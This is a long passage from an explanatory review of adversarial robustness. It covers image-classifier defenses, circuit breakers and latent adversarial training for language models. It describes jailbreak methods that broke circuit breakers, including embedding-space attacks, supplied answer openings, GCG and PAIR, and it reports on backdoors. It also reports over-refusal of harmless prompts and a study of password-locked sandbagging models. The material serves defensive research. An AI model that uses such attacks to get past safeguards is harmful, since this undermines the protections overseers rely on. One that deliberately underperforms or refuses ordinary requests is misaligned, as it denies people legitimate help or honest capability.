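The ensemble in the table shows why it helps to check how many steps an attack runs. The original paper used several attacks, but three of them were nearly identical, and all three stopped after ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Three repetitions lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of attack lowered it to zero.

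A tester can also run the right check and misread the result. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by up to half its range. At that limit, the attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, so no ten-class classifier can do better than chance, or 10%. The paper still presented its results as evidence that its gradients were sound, because accuracy fell quickly as the limit rose.

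Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that following it blindly will probably do harm. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites a series of papers that made a similar mistake with the five symptoms of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018. These papers treated the absence of the symptoms as proof that a defense was sound.

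Popovic and colleagues' counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how much to add. It shows none of the five symptoms. Under a ten-step attack, networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes were 50.9% accurate without the noise and 60.6% accurate with it. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, so the defense had made the network weaker. They recommend adding this averaged attack to the test, but don't claim that the expanded test would catch every case.

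### Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training, one of the two defenses without obfuscated gradients in the 2018 study, has held up much better. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017):

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means no pixel value may change by more than ε. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label little probability. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum trains the network as usual, but on the altered images.

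For the linear classifier with 1,000 weights of size 0.01, the simple gradient attack already solves the inner problem exactly. It lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training on the altered pictures favors weights with a smaller sum. The sum here is 10, so with ε = 0.1 the attack lowers the cat picture's score from 0.5 to −0.5. If ten inputs with weights of 0.1 could give the picture the same original score, the sum would be 1, and the attack would lower the score only to 0.4. But the classifier would then not use the other 990 inputs, which may make it less accurate on normal pictures.

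In a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at a reasonable cost, so training uses projected gradient descent to approximate it:

xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y))],

where α is the step size and Π brings the image back within the limit. For each batch of images, the computer attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to label the altered images correctly. The next batch faces a new attack on the changed network. With ten attack steps, each adjustment takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

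The attack therefore adapts to the network throughout training, and the finished classifier contains no rounding, randomness or extra loop to hide its gradients. The defense can still fail if the training attack is too weak, as it was with thermometer encoding. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several combined defenses. Adversarial training gave worse results when combined with k-Winners-Take-All, or with ME-Net, which discards random pixels and rebuilds the image, than it did alone.

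### Randomized smoothing proves a limit

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, so a better attack may always lower the measured accuracy. A certified defense comes with a proof that no change to the input up to a certain size can alter the answer. The best-known certified defense for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. The defender classifies many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label.

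Changing the image by r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote can't change much, however the network behaves. If the winning label has a share p of the votes and the noise has standard deviation σ, its share after the change is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖₂/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label is safe as long as this share stays above one half, which gives the certified radius

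R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. At half that distance, the label still has at least 88% of the vote. The defender can only estimate p by sampling, which takes thousands of runs of the network per image and leaves a small chance, set by the defender, that the certificate is wrong.

The radius is a Euclidean length, which doesn't translate well into a limit on each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. Changing all of them by 8/255, the usual limit for this dataset, gives a total change of length 1.74, three times the radius in the example. When every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers changes only up to about 2.7/255 per value.

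Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs to tests where proofs were possible, but noted in 2019 that the best uncertified defenses seemed far more robust than certified ones. They also pointed out that a certificate usually applies to particular images and doesn't cover new ones. An attacker may also exceed the certified limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, an adaptive attack on certified defenses. Its changes are larger than the certified limit but still hard to notice, so it doesn't contradict the proofs.

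### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Defenses without a proof were hard to compare while every paper used its own attack. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed a standard attack, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically. One of these divides the leading class's margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by 100, roughly what defensive distillation did, doesn't change the ratio. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth makes random square-shaped changes without using gradients.

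Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack to build *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models. They generally accept only models that have mostly nonzero gradients, classify without randomness, and contain no optimization loop. These conditions exclude most defenses with shattered, stochastic or vanishing gradients, which standard attacks handle badly.

They argue that within these limits, testers can mostly measure robustness accurately without an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues say no automated tool can do this for defenses in general. AutoAttack's inventors had tried it on four of the thirteen defenses, and on two of those it only partly succeeded, while the hand-made attacks broke the defense completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors. The two positions are largely compatible because RobustBench covers a restricted class of models and publishes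 the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated, including results from adaptive attacks. Its figures are therefore upper bounds that a better attack could lower.

The late-2020 edition of RobustBench also contains two defenses that worked on a classifier's hidden layers. "Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks" trained activations from different classes to lie far apart and kept 0.28% accuracy under attack. "Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models" added perturbations of a hidden layer to adversarial training and kept 49.12%.

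### How much accuracy survives

The usual RobustBench test on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change each color value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when the attacker targets each image.

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
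|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best model listed in 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, and AutoAttack later lowered that by only about three points. The current leading defense dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. Of the 10,000 test images, this defense gets 632 wrong without any attack, and an attacker can make it fail on another 1,997. Progress has slowed, with the best accuracy under attack rising less than eight points since late 2020.

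The leader's clean accuracy looks only one point worse than the ordinary model's, but the ordinary model is a much smaller network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the robust models on RobustBench with better reference points. The best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5%, almost six points above the leader. Where Bunzel had figures for exactly the same architecture, the robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.9 points less accurate than their ordinary counterparts. Robust models lose more accuracy on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they average 66.6% clean accuracy and 32.1% under attack.

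### Protection only against the changes defined in advance

ε in Madry's formula and the radius in randomized smoothing each define a set of changes that the defender chose beforehand. Neither method guarantees protection against a rotated picture, a sticker on a road sign or a slightly larger change to every pixel. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but doesn't protect against other threat models and scales poorly to larger networks.

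Models that are more robust to one kind of change can be less robust to another. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog and no adversarial attack. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavorable example, since adversarial training helps on average across the kinds of image damage in the same collection.

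Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on pixel changes poorly match real threats. They defend these limits as a research exercise because they are precise enough to test, and a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker.

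## How do circuit breakers work, and how were they broken?

Zou and colleagues at the company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety proposed circuit breakers in June 2024. They argued that a harmful answer depends on the same internal states whatever prompt produces it. Their method therefore starts from harmful outputs rather than from a set of permitted changes to the input, as adversarial training does.

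They also had a reason to expect more success than the inventors of image defenses. An attacker only has to change one decision to fool an image classifier. A language model writes its answer token by token, so the attacker has to keep control throughout, and the defense has a chance to interrupt at every token.

### Representation rerouting

The main version of the method, representation rerouting, uses two copies of a finished chat model. One copy stays frozen as a reference. The other keeps its original weights but gains small trainable matrices called low-rank adapters. Both copies process the same texts, and training compares their activations.

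The texts come from two sets. The first, the circuit breaker set, contains harmful requests and answers that Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored language model. They removed examples that closely resembled those in HarmBench, the standard collection of harmful requests on which they later tested the defense. In models that already refuse well, a harmful request may produce a refusing state instead of the state that training is meant to disrupt. For these models, they deleted the requests and kept the harmful answers.

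The second set, the retain set, contains texts on which the model should not change. It includes ordinary conversations and examples from XSTest, a dataset for measuring exaggerated refusals. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues added examples of correct refusals. Leaving these out made the model more robust but less capable.

On a harmful text, let a be the frozen model's activation and b the activation of the copy in training. The rerouting loss is

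L_harm = max(0, cos(a, b)), where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the frozen model's was (3, 4). The copy starts with the same activation, so the loss is 1. If training moves the copy's activation to (5, 0), the loss falls to 0.6, and at (4, −3) it reaches zero. Turning the vector further, for instance to (−3, −4), doesn't lower the loss because the formula counts every negative cosine as zero.

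On a text from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

L_retain = ‖a − b‖₂.

This penalizes any change, including a change in length. Moving from (3, 4) to (3, 5) costs 1. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, and the weights change as it proceeds:

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_harm + α(t/2T) · L_retain,

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. With α = 10, the value for Llama 3, the weights are 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. Training therefore begins by breaking the harmful activations and pays more and more attention to keeping the benign ones in place. It took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

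Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's target, a fixed random direction, but found that the loss did not converge. The right-angle target gave more stable results and let the activations move in any direction at right angles to the original.

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" tested whether the training had the intended effect by giving the defended Llama 3 the opening words of a harmful answer and comparing its activations with those of the original model. From layer 10 onward, the activations pointed in a sharply different direction from the original's while the model was still reading the opening. With another prompt, the change came only after the model had begun to write.

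The rerouting loss covers only the texts in the circuit breaker set, so protection against other harmful texts depends on how far the effect generalizes. Zou and colleagues tested this by training six versions of the defense, each on a single category of harm. The average success rate over six attacks was between 0% and 8.2% on the category used in training, but as high as 80.1% on other categories. The full defense trains on many kinds of harm at once, but the experiment shows that defenders still have to anticipate the harmful outputs, even if they don't have to anticipate the attacks.

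### The original tests

Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to two small open-weight chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They tested each model with plain harmful requests and nine attacks. The table shows the attack success rates for the plain requests and seven of the attacks.

| Attack | Mistral, original | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
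| None (plain request) | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Another language model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Gradient-guided search for a nonsense suffix (GCG) | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation into other languages | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
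| Embedding-space attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Direct edits to activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate over ten tests by 87% on Mistral, from 76.7% to 9.8%, and by 90% on Llama 3. Zou and colleagues also tested a Mistral model adversarially trained against GCG. GCG succeeded against this model 7.8% of the time, slightly less often than against the one with circuit breakers, but PAIR succeeded 59.9% of the time and supplying the start of the answer succeeded 46.9% of the time. The adversarially trained model still resisted most of the other attacks much better than the original did, and its average over all ten tests was 31.7%.

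Circuit breakers barely lowered scores on standard tests of ability. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3 from 8.05 to 8.00. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama 3. The models did refuse harmless requests more often. On 500 real user requests from the WildChat dataset, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

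Zou and colleagues also built a stronger model, Cygnet, which combined circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. The embedding-space attack succeeded against Cygnet 7.9% of the time, and the attack success rate in every other test was 0%.

Zou and colleagues also tested a model that accepts pictures as well as text. They used projected gradient descent to alter a picture so that the model would comply with a harmful request, changing each color value by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 91.0% of the time on the original model and 14.3% on the defended one. They presented this as evidence that a language model could be robust to image attacks even though image classifiers were not. In another experiment, they forced a model that can call software functions to begin its response with such a call. The defended model complied with 14%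 of harmful requests, compared with 82% for the original.

However, the image attack, GCG and the embedding-space attack all tried to make a compliant opening more likely, and none tried to keep the activations on harmful content from being rerouted. Zou and colleagues had also chosen the defense's settings by checking them against static attacks from HarmBench.

Zou and colleagues were more explicit about this gap when they tested a detector that reads the model's activations as it writes and stops the answer if they look harmful. The better of two versions reduced the average attack success rate over five tests to 14.3% on Mistral and 6.8% on Llama 3, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% for rerouting. They point out that their attacker didn't know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner had included an attacker like this in their 2017 study of image detectors, and attackers who knew about a detector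 did much better.

### A suspiciously low success rate

The embedding-space attack was the most informative test in the table, and its low success rate should have raised doubts. The attacker adds vectors to the request and can give them any values, yet the attack failed on 84% of requests for the defended Mistral model and 90% for the defended Llama 3 model. Athalye and colleagues had listed the failure of an unlimited attack as a symptom of obfuscated gradients.

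The rule doesn't carry over perfectly to language models. An attacker who can change a picture without limit can always succeed by replacing it with a real picture of another class. An attack on a language model, however, could fail because no input leads to the harmful answer any more, which is what Zou and colleagues hoped to achieve. A low success rate could therefore mean that the defense worked or that the search was poor.

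Their own figures suggested that the search was poor. The original Llama 3 could produce harmful answers, yet the unlimited attack succeeded on only 80.4% of the requests, while simply supplying the start of the answer succeeded on 84.9%. On the defended Mistral, PAIR succeeded 23.3% of the time without any access to the model's internals, while the embedding-space attack succeeded 15.7% of the time with full access. A black-box attack outperforming a white-box one is another symptom on Athalye and colleagues' list. The comparison isn't exact, because PAIR rewrites the whole request and the embedding-space attack only adds to it, but it shows that the defended model could still give harmful answers that the white-box search had missed.

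### The re-test by Schwinn and Geisler

Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler re-tested both models in July 2024. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues had earlier presented embedding-space attacks in *Soft Prompt Threats* as a danger to open-source models, and Zou and colleagues had based their own version of the attack on that work.

Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimizer, which is the rule that turns each gradient into a step, and started the search from a different point. The attack's success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3. When they judged several outputs for each request and counted the request as broken if any output was harmful, the attack succeeded on every request for both models.

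Neither the optimizer nor the starting point is specific to circuit breakers. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues needed new objectives to break several image defenses, but the old objective was enough to break circuit breakers once the search worked better. The original evaluation therefore failed at a more basic level than the choice of an adaptive attack. The closest earlier case is the ensemble of image classifiers whose inventors stopped every attack after ten small steps.

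The 57.2% and 51.7% success rates are fairer to compare with the original figures because the 100% rate allows more attempts per request, which raises any success rate. But an attacker who runs the model on their own computer can also generate several outputs and keep the best, so the 100% rate still reflects a real capability.

The extra outputs probably helped so much because an attack's score does not reliably predict whether it will succeed. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar effect in the search for nonsense suffixes. The search scores each suffix by how likely it makes a compliant opening, but a good score does not guarantee a harmful answer, and many suffixes with worse scores succeed. Circuit breakers probably make the score even less reliable. A compliant opening contains nothing harmful in itself, so an attack can obtain one and still fail a few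 words later.

Differences in judging may explain part of the increase. Zou and colleagues checked the automatic judge's verdicts by hand. Without that check, a judge may misclassify a compliant opening followed by nonsense as a harmful answer, and sampling more outputs per request makes such an error more likely. These errors could inflate the figure, but they would have to be very common to account for a rise from about 10% to over 50% with one output per request.

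Schwinn and Geisler note that their attack also breaks other models, so the result doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than the alternatives. They add that the attack suits open-weight models and not closed services, where the attacker can't insert vectors. Someone who has the weights could also use other methods, such as further training. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers, and their result is more relevant to closed services.

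Whether the re-test refutes the original claim depends on the threat model, which Zou and colleagues left ambiguous. They called the embedding-space attack unrealistically strong, but they also presented it, along with the edits to activations, as one of their "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities", and cited the low success rates as evidence that the defense withstands unforeseen attacks. They can't dismiss the attack as irrelevant when a better version succeeds, because they used it as evidence of robustness. The re-test therefore refutes the claim of robustness to embedding-space attacks, but it doesn't measure how much circuit breakers hinder an attacker who can only enter text.

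Zou and colleagues still report 15.7% and 9.6% in the main text of the version published at NeurIPS 2024, and they don't discuss the re-test there.

Similar caution applies to the 14.3% from the image experiment, which comes from the same kind of search that had proved unreliable on text. A picture is a continuous input, so an attacker can follow gradients through it much as through embeddings, and Zou and colleagues again used an objective based on a compliant opening. However, the limit on color values makes the attack weaker than an unlimited one, and the re-test figures cover only the two text models.

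### Other attacks, and refusals of harmless prompts

A few days after Gray Swan released the code and models, a short post called *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reported an independent test of the defense. It criticizes the original attacks for aiming at a particular kind of compliant opening, though this criticism applies to the optimized attacks and hardly to translated requests or jailbreaks written by people. The testers got past the defense by aiming instead for an opening that started directly with the content of the answer. They call this a moderate vulnerability. They tested only one request, so the result shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

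The testers also tried a newer white-box attack, which chooses the words of a prompt partly by their effect on the model's internal activations. It broke the defended model easily, even when they required the prompt to read as fluent text. This attack is closer to an adaptive one because it uses the activations, which the defense alters. It also avoids part of the objection to embedding-space attacks because it produces ordinary text that anyone could type, although the attacker still needs the weights to find that text.

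The post's best-known result is that the original Llama 3 refused 4% of a sample of harmless prompts, while the version with circuit breakers refused 38.5%. The testers drew the sample from *OR-Bench*, a set of 80,000 automatically generated prompts for measuring over-refusal, the tendency of a safety-trained model to reject innocent requests.

This is compatible with the 6.2% that Zou and colleagues measured on WildChat, because the two datasets contain different kinds of requests. Few of the real requests in WildChat are near the boundary between harmless and harmful, while OR-Bench concentrates on that boundary. If 5 in 100 everyday requests resembled those in OR-Bench, an increase of 34.5 percentage points in refusals of such requests would add fewer than 2 refusals per 100 everyday requests. These refusals would mainly affect people with legitimate questions about subjects such as medicines,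 crime or computer security.

Over-refusal also makes the robustness figures harder to interpret. Any model becomes harder to attack if it refuses more suspicious-looking requests, and attacks on a model that refuses everything succeed 0% of the time. A fair comparison would hold the refusal rate on harmless prompts constant. Zou and colleagues roughly did this when comparing rerouting with their detector, which they set to stop about as many WildChat answers as the rerouted model refused. They did not do it when comparing the defended models with the originals, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more requests overall rather than from better resistance to attack. Stricter refusal can't explain all of the improvement, because when the attacker supplied the start of the answer, the original Llama 3 complied 84.9% of the time and the defended version only 3.3%.

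### Attacks that circuit breakers resisted

Circuit breakers did much better against attacks prepared for a different model. Kumar and colleagues trained a language model to write nonsense suffixes that jailbreak Llama 2. With 200 suffixes per request, they got harmful answers to 95 of 100 test requests from the undefended model, counting only answers that two automatic judges both classified as harmful. When they added circuit breakers to Llama 2 with the published training code and tried again on the same 100 requests, none of the attacks worked.

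On a larger set of 520 requests, which included most of those used to train the suffix generator, the attack succeeded on 10, or just under 2%. It found 65 suffixes that worked. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the defense recognizes harmful activations only when they resemble those in its training data. That would fit Zou and colleagues' earlier finding that protection was uneven across categories.

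The fall from 95% to 0% would matter to an attacker who relies on ready-made suffixes. But the generator had learned from successes against the undefended Llama 2, so this was a transfer attack that was not adapted to circuit breakers. A generator trained on successes against the defended model would be a stricter test. The 10 broken requests show that such successes exist, though they may be rare and hard to collect.

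The second piece of favorable evidence comes from research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, trained models to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the correct answers without the password by editing activations:

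h → h − (h·v)v + t·v.

Here h is an activation and v is a direction of length 1 that separates the locked state from the unlocked one. The edit replaces h's component along v with t, the value measured in the unlocked state. If v points along the first coordinate and t is 9, the edit changes (2, 5) to (9, 5).

On a model with only the password lock, this edit recovered 99% of the lost accuracy. Le and colleagues then added rerouting on top of the lock, so that prompts without the password produced rerouted activations. The same edit now recovered −11%, meaning the model did slightly worse than before the edit. Fine-tuning and simpler edits recovered at most 19%. A more flexible transformation restored the activations almost perfectly along the direction that mattered, but recovered none of the accuracy. Their explanation is that rerouting acts again every time the model processes the text,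 so later layers undo a repair made earlier.

In this experiment, rerouting blocked access to the model's knowledge without removing it. With the password, the model's accuracy stayed within four percentage points of its ceiling, and removing the rerouting adapter restored the ordinary lock. This is at odds with the idea, which Zou and colleagues put forward in 2024, that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful output.

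Le and colleagues found weaker protection in a circuit-broken model that another team had released. After the attack, the model seemed to regain 89% of its lost performance when judged only by the letters it chose. But much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery was 35% when they counted only coherent answers, so looking at the letters alone would have greatly overestimated the attack.

Le and colleagues worked out each of these edits once and applied it to every question. They also trained a single set of input vectors for all questions, which recovered at most 2%. Schwinn and Geisler had instead run a new search for each request, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks break circuit breakers.

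## What does latent adversarial training protect against?

Circuit breakers move a model's activations on harmful text away from their original values, but their training doesn't include a search for ways to reverse this shift. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches at every step for changes to the activations that would restore harmful behavior, and trains the model to behave well despite them.

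### One training step

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into f, which turns an input x into activations, and g, which turns the activations into an output. LAT then solves

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for all the weights, yᵢ for the correct output and L for the loss. This is the formula for adversarial training on images, except that δ changes the activations instead of the pixels.

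Suppose f turns a harmful request into the activation (2, 1), g computes the score s = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, and the model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The score is 2, so the model refuses 88% of the time. With ε = 3, the most damaging change is δ = (−1.8, −2.4), which lowers the score to −1 and the refusal rate to 27%. Training holds this δ fixed and adjusts the weights of f and g to make refusal more likely at the altered activation, (0.2, −1.4). The next training step searches for a new δ against the updated model. In a real network, projected gradient descent does the search, as it does for images.

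The model can also lower its loss by making its activations larger, which is less useful. If f doubled the activation to (4, 2), the same δ would leave a score of 1 and a refusal rate of 73%. Goodfellow and colleagues saw activations grow like this in 2014. Casper and colleagues keep the altered activations within the range of the unaltered ones in the same batch so that the search avoids irrelevant regions, but they concede that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

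### From pixel changes to unforeseen failures

LAT comes from image classification. In 2018, Swami Sankaranarayanan and colleagues trained classifiers while perturbing their hidden layers, and Casper and colleagues credit this work with better accuracy on normal images and more resistance to small pixel changes. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that adversarially trained networks withstood pixel changes but remained highly vulnerable to hidden-layer changes, and added LAT to fix this. Under AutoAttack, this defense kept about five points more accuracy than the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) used hidden-layer perturbations to improve a form of adversarial training that needs less compute because it takes only one attack step.

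Those papers were about small pixel changes. Casper and colleagues wanted to protect against failures that a developer had not foreseen, such as new kinds of attack and backdoors. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behavior that someone plants by poisoning the training data and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The threat model excludes attackers who can edit activations. Casper and colleagues perturb activations only to train the model, on the theory that very different inputs can cause a failure through similar internal states, so one perturbation may represent many inputs nobody has thought of.

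They compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with random perturbations of the activations. They planted eight backdoors in an ImageNet classifier, trained it further on clean images with each method, and then tested it against the triggers and 18 kinds of attack that none of the methods had trained on. For each method, they traced the best trade-offs between normal accuracy and robustness. LAT improved these trade-offs 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors triggered by a patch in the picture, and 1.5% more for backdoors triggered by a natural feature. Most runs of ordinary adversarial training left the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than before.

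The advantage was much smaller on text, where the rival method perturbed the input embeddings. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's improvement was about 1% greater. Casper and colleagues also used two datasets to try to make Llama 2 forget harmful text and the backdoors planted in it. LAT was better at removing the same backdoors with one dataset and worse with the other. In some settings, all three methods made a backdoor harder to remove. Casper and colleagues chose which layer LAT would perturb by trying several and looking for good results, but the rival method offered no such choice. They did not test LAT against jailbreaks.

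### Which inputs does the bound cover?

LAT trains a model to withstand the worst perturbation of size at most ε to the latent representation f(x). If an unforeseen input x′ satisfies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε, that perturbation is at least as harmful as x′, so a model that withstands it also withstands x′, whatever x′ looks like.

Anyone can check this condition for a given text by running the model, but not for a jailbreak that nobody has found yet. A limit on changes to activations matches no known set of texts, unlike a limit of 8/255 on the change to each color value, which defines a set of pictures. Harmful prompts may therefore fall outside the activation limit. In the usual setup, δ changes the activations only at the positions of the original prompt, so a jailbreak that adds twenty words has no exact counterpart among the perturbations. The bound doesn't cover fine-tuning, which changes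 f and g themselves. Casper and colleagues note that some altered activations correspond to no real input, so part of the training may go into preventing failures that can't occur.

Experiments must therefore settle whether robustness inside the bound carries over to text. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect evidence that it does in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They attacked 65 models from which they or others had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge, and found that models more vulnerable to perturbed activations also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. The link was weaker for a secret text attack supplied by the UK AI Security Institute, which better represents the attacks a developer wouldn't foresee. Also, a correlation between vulnerabilities to two kinds of attack doesn't establish that training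 against one protects against the other.

### Aiming the perturbation at a harmful answer

In the original version of LAT, the search only pushes the model away from the right output. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a target. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The search looks for a perturbation within the bound that minimizes

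L_attack = −log P(r | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(c | f(x) + δ)),

which makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. Training then keeps δ in place and changes the weights to minimize the same expression with r and c exchanged. A further term, computed without any perturbation, preserves the model's behavior on ordinary requests. The perturbations act on four layers at once, each with its own bound, and only while the model reads the request.

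Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on Llama 3 8B with plain requests and five attacks. Their refusal training made refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. The third column of figures gives results for refusal training combined with both LAT and adversarial training on the input embeddings.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding training and LAT |
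|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, an older gradient-guided search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many example dialogues | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Average | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |

This is the clearest improvement over ordinary refusal training, but it took nine times as much computation, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. Compliance with harmless requests stayed at 99.8%, though another language model had written those requests for the test. In a separate comparison, the untargeted version did much worse against GCG and a supplied opening.

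It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from LAT, because the Llama 3 experiments did not include a model with embedding training alone. The attacks succeeded against the Llama 2 model with embedding training alone between 0% and 4.3% of the time, so LAT had little left to improve. On Llama 2, LAT combined with embedding training matched or beat R2D2, which runs GCG during training, on all but one measure, and it used over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

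The rates also depend heavily on the automatic judge. With a second judge, PAIR's success rate against the Llama 2 model with embedding training was 17.7% instead of 3.0%, though Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that the more lenient count included many false successes. The methods ranked similarly under both judges, so their ranking is more reliable than the rates. None of the tests changed activations or embeddings. The team also found ways to jailbreak the defended Llama 3 by hand.

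LAT helped more against backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that another team had trained to answer harmfully when a trigger appeared, and tried to remove the behavior without using the trigger. A reward model gave safer answers higher scores. With the trigger present, one model's average score was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after preference training with LAT. The defenders knew roughly what kind of harmful answer to look for and had examples of it, so the result is evidence that LAT can protect against unknown inputs when the defender knows which output to prevent.

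Third, they used LAT for unlearning, adding it to RMU, which scrambles activations on dangerous subjects, and to one other method. They then retrained the models on only two examples from the forbidden material. Models without LAT regained an average of 74.7% of the knowledge they had lost, compared with 59.9% for models with LAT. For RMU on biology, retraining raised accuracy to 50.3% without LAT and 43.0% with it. These are averages over three runs, with standard errors of 5.8 and 7.4 points, so the difference could be chance.

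### Perturbing the embeddings instead

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) perturb the input embeddings, before any layer has processed them. These perturbations are closer to the text than LAT's are, but almost none of them correspond to actual words, so the training protects against text attacks only if robustness to changes in the embeddings carries over to changes in the text.

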